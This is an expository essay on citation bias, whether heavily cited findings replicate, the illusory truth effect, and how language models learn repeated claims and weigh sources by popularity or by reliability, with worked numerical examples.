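Whether supportive results are cited more can also depend on how researchers define "supportive". *Determinants of Citation in Epidemiological Studies on Phthalates* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2020) examined research on phthalates, which are chemicals used in plastics. It found that neither statistical significance nor a conclusion that phthalates were harmful made citation more likely. However, studies whose main estimate pointed towards harm had about 2.5 times the odds of being cited as those whose estimate did not. *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2021) compared six citation networks and found evidence of citation bias in four. In all six, authors tended to cite themselves, well-cited colleagues and prominent journals.

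Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific Citations Favor Positive Results*, reviewed 52 studies of citation bias, of which 29 found it, 11 did not and 12 had mixed results. On average, statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as non-significant ones, and papers whose conclusions supported the hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as other papers. Greenberg's network is an extreme case, in which the average supportive data paper had more than 20 times as many citations as the average critical one. If a field had equal numbers of papers on each side, a ratio of 1.6 would still give the less cited side 38 per cent of citations, enough for an attentive reader to notice it.

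These averages are uncertain. Gøtzsche, in *Citation bias* (2021), points out that the review missed two relevant papers of his, although both had "reference bias" in their titles. He also objects to studies in which the bias disappears after adjustment for the prestige of the journal. If significant results are easier to publish in prominent journals, and those journals bring citations, the adjustment removes part of the bias being measured. In one case he describes, reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones, possibly because the unsupportive trials were newer. Nobody has drawn a random sample of scientific claims and mapped the citations behind each. Researchers often choose a claim because it is important or disputed, so we can't estimate from the published cases what share of accepted facts rest on a cascade.

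The ordinary errors that feed cascades are easier to count. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources cited for them. About 17 per cent of the statements misrepresented the source, 8 per cent seriously, and the rates had not improved since the 1980s. If each link in a chain of five citations had an independent 8 per cent chance of a serious error, about a third of such chains would contain at least one.

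In practice, the errors are not independent. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, used a language model to score how closely 13 million citing sentences matched the best-fitting sentence in the cited paper. Most scores were moderate. When one paper had described a source loosely, later papers that cited both tended to describe the source loosely too. Still, most mistakes seem to be new rather than copied. An earlier study of frequently cited biomedical papers, which Liu, Xu and Huang (2026) describe in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, linked only about a fifth of inaccurate citations to an existing chain of error.

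## Are heavily cited findings more reliable?

Even if authors often misquote their sources, a citation count could still be a useful sign of reliability, provided they cite sound findings more often than unsound ones. Checking this requires a measure of soundness that doesn't depend on reputation. The usual measure is replication, which means testing a published finding again with new data. Since 2015, large teams have tried to replicate batches of published studies, and other researchers have compared the results with the original papers' citation counts.

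### Eighty papers and a gap of 153 citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations with replication results for 80 papers from three replication projects: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. The projects drew on experimental papers that a few leading journals had published in a set period, so the replicators had not simply picked famous or doubtful work. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted a finding as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or lower. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.

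By the end of 2019, the papers that replicated had on average 153 fewer citations than the papers that didn't, after adjustment for differences between the three projects. The gap was about 16 citations a year.

The first figure is a difference in citations, so a replicable paper with 100 citations would correspond to a non-replicable one with 253. People often misread it as a ratio, which would give the second paper 15,300, partly because the article's wording is that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less". A difference of 153 citations is still large. In 2016, recent papers in *Nature* and *Science* received around 40 citations a year, those in the two economics journals 6 to 10, and those in the three psychology journals 3 to 6.

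Specialists had some idea which papers would fail to replicate. Before the replications, researchers in each field bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, where prices reflect the traders' estimate of the chance of success. On average, the papers that traders thought less likely to replicate had more citations.

The citation gap did not close after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12 per cent of later papers citing the failed findings acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence, so criticism can't explain the extra citations. Papers that cited failed findings were themselves cited about as often as those that cited successful ones, with averages of 25.6 and 23.7 citations.

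### How firm is the gap?

The 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary. A replication with a p-value of 0.04 counts as a success and one with 0.06 as a failure, though the two provide almost the same evidence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used a measure without a cutoff, the size of the effect in the replication divided by its size in the original. Papers whose effects reappeared at full size had 85 fewer citations than papers whose effects vanished. This difference is in the same direction as the one found using the cutoff, but the evidence is weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

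Eighty papers is also a small sample, because a few papers collect far more citations than the rest. Only eight of the *Nature* and *Science* papers failed to replicate, so 1,600 extra citations to one of them would raise the group's average by 200. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy ran dozens of versions of their analysis and reached similar conclusions, but every version used much the same papers.

The result also depends on comparing papers within the same project. When all three projects are pooled without adjustments, papers with weaker replications (higher p-values) tended to have slightly fewer citations, the reverse of the main finding. This is probably because *Nature* and *Science* papers have more citations than psychology papers and also replicated more often (62 per cent against 39 per cent). Pooling therefore mixes the effect of the journal with the effect of the finding, so the adjusted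 comparison is better. Still, the main finding deserves less confidence than its headline suggests, because its direction changes with the method of comparison.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant in psychology alone. *Revised* (Arslan, 2019) reanalysed 99 studies from the psychology project and estimated that those that replicated had 0.4 per cent more citations than those that didn't, but the margin of error ran from about a third fewer citations to about half more. These data can't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

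In none of these analyses do replicable papers have the clear citation advantage that would make citations a good proxy for reliability. It is much less certain that non-replicable papers are cited more.

### Do citations fall after a failed replication?

Citations could be a poor guide to reliability when a paper is new and become a better one as checks accumulate. But researchers would have to stop citing findings that fail those checks.

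Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 that a project tried to replicate, with results published in 2015. Failed replication reduced an article's citations by only 5 to 9 per cent compared with successful replication, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication attempt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figure was higher, at 12 per cent, partly because they looked only at findings that failed to replicate and counted any mention of failure or mixed evidence. Von Hippel recommends that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and that search engines rank replications higher.

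Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found a clearer effect in a larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They collected 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citations. On average, citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, a decline of 14 per cent, and the shortfall grew with time. Because Clark and colleagues compared papers with their own past, they didn't need to assume that failed and successful papers were otherwise alike. But something else might have reduced the citations, such as growing criticism of older research methods.

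Researchers can keep citing a finding favourably even after strong evidence against it appears. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four well-known psychology findings that replications in many laboratories had strongly contradicted, and found only a small drop in favourable citations.

These results are fairly consistent with each other. Authors seem to react to failed replications, but slowly. If a paper has three times as many citations as its rival, losing 14 per cent of its new citations hardly affects which of the two ranks higher.

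### How selection can make fame a bad sign

More heavily cited findings can be less reliable even if interesting research is no less sound than dull research, because readers see only what journals accept.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers. For each paper, one coin flip decides whether it is interesting and another decides whether its finding is sound, so the two qualities are unrelated. The journal accepts every paper that is interesting, sound, or both.

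| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 250 accepted | 250 accepted |
| Dull | 250 accepted | 250 rejected |

Suppose a journal rejects only papers that are both dull and unsound. It publishes 250 dull papers, all of them sound, and 500 interesting papers, half of them sound. If interesting papers receive 100 citations each and dull ones 20, the journal's sound papers average 60 citations and its unsound papers average 100. If the journal had accepted every submission, both groups would have averaged 60. Rejecting the dull, unsound papers created the link between citations and unsoundness, because it removed the unsound papers that would have had few citations. Statisticians call this collider bias.

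Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest a similar explanation for their result. Editors and referees may expect an interesting finding to be less robust and accept it anyway. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy can't test this because they have no data on rejected papers.

Surprising findings could also be less reliable even if editors and referees hold them to the same standard as other findings. Suppose studies detect 80 per cent of real effects and wrongly report an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. If half the ideas that researchers test are true, 94 per cent of positive results will be correct. If the ideas are surprising and only a tenth of them are true, the figure falls to 64 per cent. If people also cite surprising results more, the more heavily cited results will be less reliable on average.

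In the coin-flip example, two thirds of the journal's papers are sound, compared with half of all submissions. Publication in a selective journal can therefore be a good sign even if a high citation count within that journal is a bad one.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-examine 324 papers that rely on 13 natural experiments, which are outside events such as a change in trading rules that affects only some firms. The agents re-estimated each paper's main claim under many defensible choices of sample, outcome and statistical method. On average, only 25 per cent of these versions supported the published claim. Among papers on the same experiment, that share was 8 percentage points lower outside the leading journals (p = 0.054). Claims about the most popular experiments, those reused in the most papers, were no less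 robust on average. A claim can pass these robustness tests and still fail with new data.

A journal's selection criteria matter as much as its selectivity. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) explains that a stricter statistical threshold for publication raises replicability, because the findings that pass it tend to come from studies with more statistical power. Selecting for interesting findings has no such benefit. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy favour registered reports, where referees judge a study's design before anyone collects the data, so an exciting result can't sway them.

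### Replication on a larger scale

In April 2026, SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published results from a much broader sample of social science. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) by the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications.

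*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55 per cent of the claims. Weighting each paper equally, so that papers with several claims didn't dominate, lowered the figure to 49 per cent. The replications were large enough that most would have detected an effect of the original size. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

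The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest came from combining the original and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The strictest definition required the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error. Anyone who relates citations to replication has to choose one of these definitions, and the choice could change the answer.

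Tyner and colleagues did not examine which features of a paper were associated with success. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues compared SCORE's tests of repeatability with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring direction, was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure covers a mix of indicators and is not an estimate for citations.

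One of SCORE's forecasters, a non-academic who writes as Alvaro de Menard, analysed 250 articles from the programme's prediction markets in the blog post *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It* (2020). The correlation between an article's citations per year and the market's estimate of its chance of replicating was −0.05. He also found no relationship between the estimates and the standing of the journal, which conflicts with Gao and Xiao's result for finance.

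De Menard's figure is the correlation between citations and forecasts of replication, because the replication results did not yet exist. If the correlation with actual outcomes were also −0.05, and half of all papers replicated, about 47 or 48 per cent of the more-cited half would replicate, compared with 52 or 53 per cent of the less-cited half. A difference that small would not help someone decide whether to believe a particular paper. The true correlation could be stronger in either direction, since the forecasts were imperfect.

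### Can people and machines do better than a citation count?

SCORE tested two ways of gathering human forecasts of whether claims would replicate. Replication Markets used surveys and betting, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues) checked both against 37 replications. The markets classified 73 per cent of claims correctly and the discussion groups 68 per cent. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either method would have rated the first as more likely to replicate about 76 per cent of the time. With only 37 replications, the true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

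Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, reports that earlier markets did about as well, with 73 per cent accuracy across four studies and 103 replications. He adds that a simple model using only the original p-value did nearly as well. This fits Gao and Xiao's finding that claims with stronger original test statistics were more robust. A paper's p-values may therefore be a better guide to its reliability than its citations.

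Running a replication is much more informative than predicting its result, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. They found a correlation of 0.43 between prediction market prices and replication outcomes, with an uncertainty interval from 0.07 to 0.69.

Machines did worse than people in SCORE. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems, one using a prediction market populated by bots. The systems partly reproduced the spread of human judgements but failed to tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

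Later systems have improved. In a public competition, teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored them by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, on 132 claims, but every team's best model did in the second, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51 to 63 per cent between the two rounds. That is better than chance but still below the human forecasters' accuracy, though the systems and the forecasters judged different claims.

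AI may help more by making it easier to check findings directly. Gao and Xiao note that human teams in an earlier project spent an average of 13 working days reproducing each article and testing its robustness. Their AI agents did similar work for hundreds of papers, but reproduced the main estimate for only 42 per cent of the claims that reported an effect in a particular direction. Some of those failures may be due to differences in the data or mistakes by the agents.

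### What a citation count measures

Researchers reasonably treat a paper's citation count as a measure of its influence, and hiring and promotion committees use it that way. The count also depends on how long the paper has been available, how many people work on its subject and how interesting they find it.

Authors can have good reasons to cite a finding that turns out to be wrong. A reader commenting on de Menard's post, in LessWrong's *Really interesting analysis of social science papers and replication markets*, points out that many citations refer to a concept that a study introduced or discussed, which may remain useful even if the study's result does not hold up. De Menard's complaint that science fails to give citations to true claims is therefore partly a complaint that citations don't serve a purpose authors never intended.

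Readers make a mistake when they treat influence as reliability. Dougherty and Horne (2022) used data from 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences and concluded that citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality. The replication studies suggest the same. In published social science, a high citation count should change a reader's confidence in a paper's main finding very little.

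That conclusion may not extend to fields where researchers must rely on a result to do their own work. If hundreds of laboratories use a chemical method and get the products they expect, each use is an informal test of the method. But a citation count also includes passing mentions, so someone has to read the citing papers to find out how many tests there have been.

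## How does repetition become belief in people and in language models?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Language models also learn claims that are repeated in their training text, though by a different mechanism.

### The illusory truth effect

In the standard experiment, which dates from 1977, people read a list of plausible statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Later they rate the truth of statements on a second list, some repeated from the first and some new. On average they give the repeated statements higher ratings, whether or not the statements are true.

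Almost all such studies stopped at three repetitions. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) went up to 27. Their participants first rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which came up many times. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The table gives the average ratings in their two experiments, which had 51 and 57 participants.

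| Times seen a week earlier | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once raised its truth rating by half a point or slightly more. In the second experiment, 26 more showings added about as much again. The curve is roughly logarithmic, so each repetition adds less than the one before, and the differences beyond nine repetitions could be due to chance. All the statements were true, so repetition made these participants' ratings more accurate. Other experiments have found similar increases for false statements.

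Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies and estimated an average effect of g = 0.37, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first encountered a statement. It was 0.42 if they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 if they judged whether it was true. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but a sign that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average.

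Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that repetition probably affects belief even in obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. Researchers once thought that it could not. The study asked about 500 people to judge 80 statements ranging from absurd to obviously true. Repetition raised the share of statements judged true from 48 to 52 per cent, with the largest changes for statements of middling plausibility.

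Their simulations show that this pattern would appear even if repetition raised belief in every statement equally. If repetition raises a person's confidence by five percentage points, a rise from 48 to 53 per cent changes the answer from "not true" to "true", but a rise from 3 to 8 per cent doesn't change it. The results are consistent with an equal boost for all statements, but yes-or-no answers can't show whether people became slightly more confident that the Earth is square.

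### When familiarity is a reasonable cue

The effect of repetition on belief is very robust. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. In some experiments, people were also more likely to believe statements that rhymed or stood out clearly from the background. The evidence that ease of processing increases belief even without repetition is weaker, because changes in visual contrast have produced mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

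In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use Bayes' rule to work out when ease of processing is a sensible guide to truth. Suppose that hearing a statement makes it easier to process by the same amount whether it is true or false. Then the probability that an easy statement is true equals the proportion of true statements among those the person has heard. If that proportion is 90 per cent, someone who believes whatever feels easy will be right 90 per cent of the time. But ease can't help this person choose between two rival claims heard equally often.

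Reber and Unkelbach also give a reason people may hear true statements more often than false ones. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and many incorrect ones, so people who know the height all repeat the same number, while people who guess give different numbers. The argument fails once a particular falsehood becomes established. For example, the many authors who misused the 1980 letter on opioids all repeated much the same error.

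People can learn to treat ease as a sign that a statement is false. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants practised on statements where the easy-to-read ones were always false. Afterwards they judged easier statements less likely to be true. People rarely get such clear feedback outside the laboratory. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that advertisers can repeat misleading claims to exploit people's habit of treating ease as a sign of truth.

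Even when people have a good cue, they don't always follow it. If one option is right 75 per cent of the time, they tend to choose it about 75 per cent of the time, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. They are then right 62.5 per cent of the time, but would be right 75 per cent of the time if they always chose that option.

### From training frequency to output

The main stage of training pushes a language model towards probability matching. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its penalty, the prediction loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for a hesitant one.

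Suppose that 70 per cent of comparable passages say a teaching tool works and 30 per cent say it doesn't. If the model gives "works" a probability of q, its average loss is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the average loss is 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model gives the two answers equal probability, and to 0.76 if it gives "works" a probability of 0.9. If the model were certain of "works", the loss would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to the answer in the other 30 per cent of passages. The best prediction is therefore a probability of 0.7 for "works", even if the tool doesn't work.

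A real model only approximates this because its capacity and data are limited. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss still pushes models towards the frequencies in their text. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, simply rescaling them would reduce the loss.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the system chooses from its probabilities. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, about 70 of 100 conversations will include the claim that the tool works. If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will include that claim, even if the split is only 51 to 49. If answers picked the second way later made up half of all passages on the subject, the majority claim's share would rise from 70 to 85 per cent without any new evidence.

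Later training can also make the answer sound more certain. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would average 0.7 points by answering and none by declining, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, the model would average −2 points by answering and would score higher by declining.

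The effect of repetition levels off in this arithmetic, roughly as Hassan and Barber found in people. If the training text contains one correction, a model that matches frequencies gives a false claim a probability of 50 per cent when the claim appears once, 90 per cent when it appears nine times and 96 per cent when it appears 27 times. With 27 corrections, the last figure would fall back to 50 per cent, because only the proportions matter. Repetition in a model's input can also influence it, although *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) found higher truth ratings for repeated statements in only three of four models.

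In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when true and false answers are equally common. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability and split the other half among the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) gave the correct solution 59 per cent. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution about 49 per cent, which is no preference. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no preference either.

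The models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when the consistent false rule made up 60 per cent of the text, and in 90 per cent when it made up 80 per cent. In one exception to the main pattern, the models slightly favoured the truth over a false rule that corrupted only one step of each solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

These experiments fit Reber and Unkelbach's point about the pyramid, since truth has an advantage over scattered errors but not over an error that everyone shares. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger. Those models also learn from text on many subjects, so other text may contradict a false claim.

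### How context changes the frequency

The 70 per cent in the example was the share among comparable passages, and a model can learn which passages are comparable. Suppose 1,000 passages discuss whether people use only ten per cent of their brains. Of these, 200 come from neuroscience textbooks, and 10 of those endorse the claim. The other 800 come from self-help websites, and 690 of those endorse it. Overall, 70 per cent of the passages endorse the myth, but only 5 per cent of the textbook passages do, compared with 86 per cent of the website passages.

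A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 everywhere has an average loss of 0.61. If it uses the surrounding text to tell the two kinds of passage apart, it can reduce the loss to 0.36. Training therefore rewards a model for learning that expert writing and rumours are worded differently, although nobody has told it which to believe.

The model's answer then depends on which kind of passage the question resembles. A question phrased like a self-help forum post may bring out the myth, while one phrased like an exam question may bring out the correction. Developers can later train the model to answer in the careful style by default, which changes many answers at once.

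This works only where expert writing is more accurate than other writing. In the muscle disease literature that Greenberg studied, the unsupported claim about beta amyloid appeared in medical papers with citations and technical language. A model that had learned to imitate experts would have repeated it.

### Popular misconceptions and rare facts

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The best model they tried answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94 per cent truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned to imitate human text more closely, including its mistakes.

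Later training has reduced this problem. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on people's preferences, or similar methods, made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Before that stage, progress seems erratic. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested many versions of two openly released models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, saved during training. They showed each version obviously true and obviously false claims with the correct labels, then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly on such claims. Scores rose and fell suddenly instead of improving steadily, even though results on ordinary tests were stable. Across the whole set of tests, the larger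 model relied less on shallow patterns but still reverted to them at times.

Rarely mentioned facts cause a different problem, because a model has few examples to learn from. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that, for facts that follow no pattern, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will have an error rate of about the fraction of those facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

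*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises two 2023 studies of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that retrieval worked for facts the models could not recall.

When the largest recent models fail to answer a factual question, they have often stored the fact but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to that fact and asked it to supply the missing part. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without that text.

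GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Reasoning before answering let the models recover 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, so obscure facts from elsewhere may be less well stored.

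A model may also know an obscure subject but give only the more common account of it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, keeping only those for which they could find authoritative support for each answer. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave every listed answer for 52 per cent of the questions and only some of the answers for nearly all the rest. Larger models and more reasoning improved the results but did not solve the problem. Models tended to favour the account that more documents supported, and they gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the less common account.

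An answer that leaves out a conflicting account can still be correct. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as the 27th. She was born on the 26th and baptised the next day, so a model that gives only the earlier date is correct. But a model that tends to leave out the less common account would also do so when that account is the right one.

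### Does a model separate "true" from "likely to be said"?

Even if a model's answers depend on how often a claim is repeated, its internal states could still contain information about whether the claim is true. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside the model as it processes the statement.

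True statements are usually also likely ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth may only detect familiar wording. Suppose researchers train a probe on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Either kind of probe would label the first sentence true and the second false, so success on such examples can't show which kind the researchers have built. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates a similar ambiguity with instructions. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where a model follows its instructions, the probe can't distinguish the true answer from the instructed one, even if the model's internal states contain the truth in a readable form.

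For *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate likely from unlikely text, using no factual statements, and then tested them on true and false statements. Probes built from a new measure of the model's internal workings performed better on the factual statements than probes built from the usual measure. The researchers take this as evidence that the new measure captures how a model produces truthful statements. The result could also mean that the true statements in these test sets tend to be the more plausible ones, in which case a good score would not show that a probe detects truth itself.

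*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on 16 models and found that those with only two categories, true and false, partly tracked truth but also responded to irrelevant patterns. They often labelled statements that were neither true nor false as one or the other, with high confidence. Probes with a third category for such statements did substantially better, so some of the earlier failures came from the probes' design.

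*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that only capable models have a consistent internal distinction between true and false statements. According to the paper, probes may not measure truth itself, and nobody has established whether models use the information probes detect when they answer. A probe could therefore correctly identify a claim as false even though the model repeats it.

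## Does a model trust a source for its popularity or its reliability?

In this section, "trust" means only that a language model's answer moves towards what a source says. When a model looks something up, the documents it receives usually name their sources. A careful reader gives more weight to a site that checks its facts. A model can do this only if it has learned which sites are accurate and uses that knowledge when it answers. If it has mainly learned which sites are famous, it will give more weight to those.

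### An experiment with 132 news outlets

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues measured this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), running about 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. In each trial, they asked a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984, and recorded the model's answer. They then told the model what figure a named news outlet had given and asked it to answer again. The outlet's figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

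The study used 132 news outlets, chosen so that popularity and reliability varied separately. It measured popularity with Open PageRank, which scores a website by the links to it, and reliability with a composite of ratings from several organisations that assess news sites. Three levels of popularity and two of reliability made six groups of 22 outlets, including reliable outlets that few sites link to and unreliable ones that many do.

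Let P₁ be the model's first answer, P₂ its second answer, C the outlet's claim, T the truth and R the outlet's reliability. The two main measures are:

Δ = |P₁ − P₂| (how far the model moved)

source discernment = ρ(Δ, R)

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I), where I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the largest moves always go with the highest values of the other quantity and 0 if the two are unrelated. I is how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer was. Africa has 54 countries, so a model that first says 50 is off by 4. A claim of 53 is off by 1, so its I is 4 − 1 = 3, and a claim of 40 is off by 14, so its I is 4 − 14 = −10. A model with good truth discernment moves further for the first claim than for the second.

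The correlation between the models' moves and an outlet's reliability was 0.03, and the correlation with its popularity was 0.07. The second is about twice the first, but both are close to zero. Squaring them shows that reliability accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in the models' moves and popularity for about 0.5 per cent. The most obvious result is that the outlet's name hardly affected the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness, and they may be right.

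The measure may explain some of this weakness. Δ is in the units of each question, so an answer in the thousands can move by hundreds, while an answer about how many legs a bird has can move by only one or two. Pooling such questions would obscure any effect of the source. A second measure avoids this problem. It compares trials on the same question with the same multiplier, and counts how often the model's answer moved further for the more reliable outlet. All 13 models scored 51 or 52 per cent, where chance would give 50. But ties count as half, so a model that ignored every outlet, or copied every outlet, would also score 50.

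Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment. It rose from 0.13 in GPT-5-mini to 0.22 in GPT-5, the highest score of any model, although the larger of the two Qwen models did worse than the smaller. Source discernment showed no such trend. No model scored above 0.06, and GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o. A likely reason is that good reasoning can be enough to detect an implausible figure, whereas judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

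Even truth discernment was low. When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed that answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1 against 21.3 per cent of all trials). Models also made the best use of outside claims on the sets of questions where their own answers were most accurate. This is a problem for retrieval, which is meant to help where a model's knowledge is poor.

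### Inside the test, reliability did not predict truth

Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned claims to outlets at random to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim. As a result, an outlet with an excellent record was no more likely to give the true figure than one with a terrible record, and a model that trusted the better outlets would not have answered more questions correctly. The score therefore measures whether a model follows a sensible rule, but not how many mistakes it makes by not following it.

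The models could not determine that the names were uninformative, so they had no reason to drop the rule. Nearly all of the 299 American chatbot users surveyed agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source. Still, ignoring the source was often reasonable in this experiment, because the model's first answer was already correct in more than a third of trials. A model might also judge it unlikely that a careful newspaper had ever printed a figure three times too high, which would narrow the gap between good outlets and bad ones.

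A model might also discount the outlet because it had only the user's report of what the outlet said. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that the models' own web searches had found the outlet's figure. The correlations with reliability ranged from 0.002 to 0.037, and none was distinguishable from zero. Relying on the user's report therefore doesn't explain the result, at least in those two small models.

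### Invented newspapers with invented circulations

Real outlets differ in much more than popularity and reliability, and a model may have learned about their politics or their readers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed these differences by inventing the sources and the facts. They tested 13 openly released models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two.

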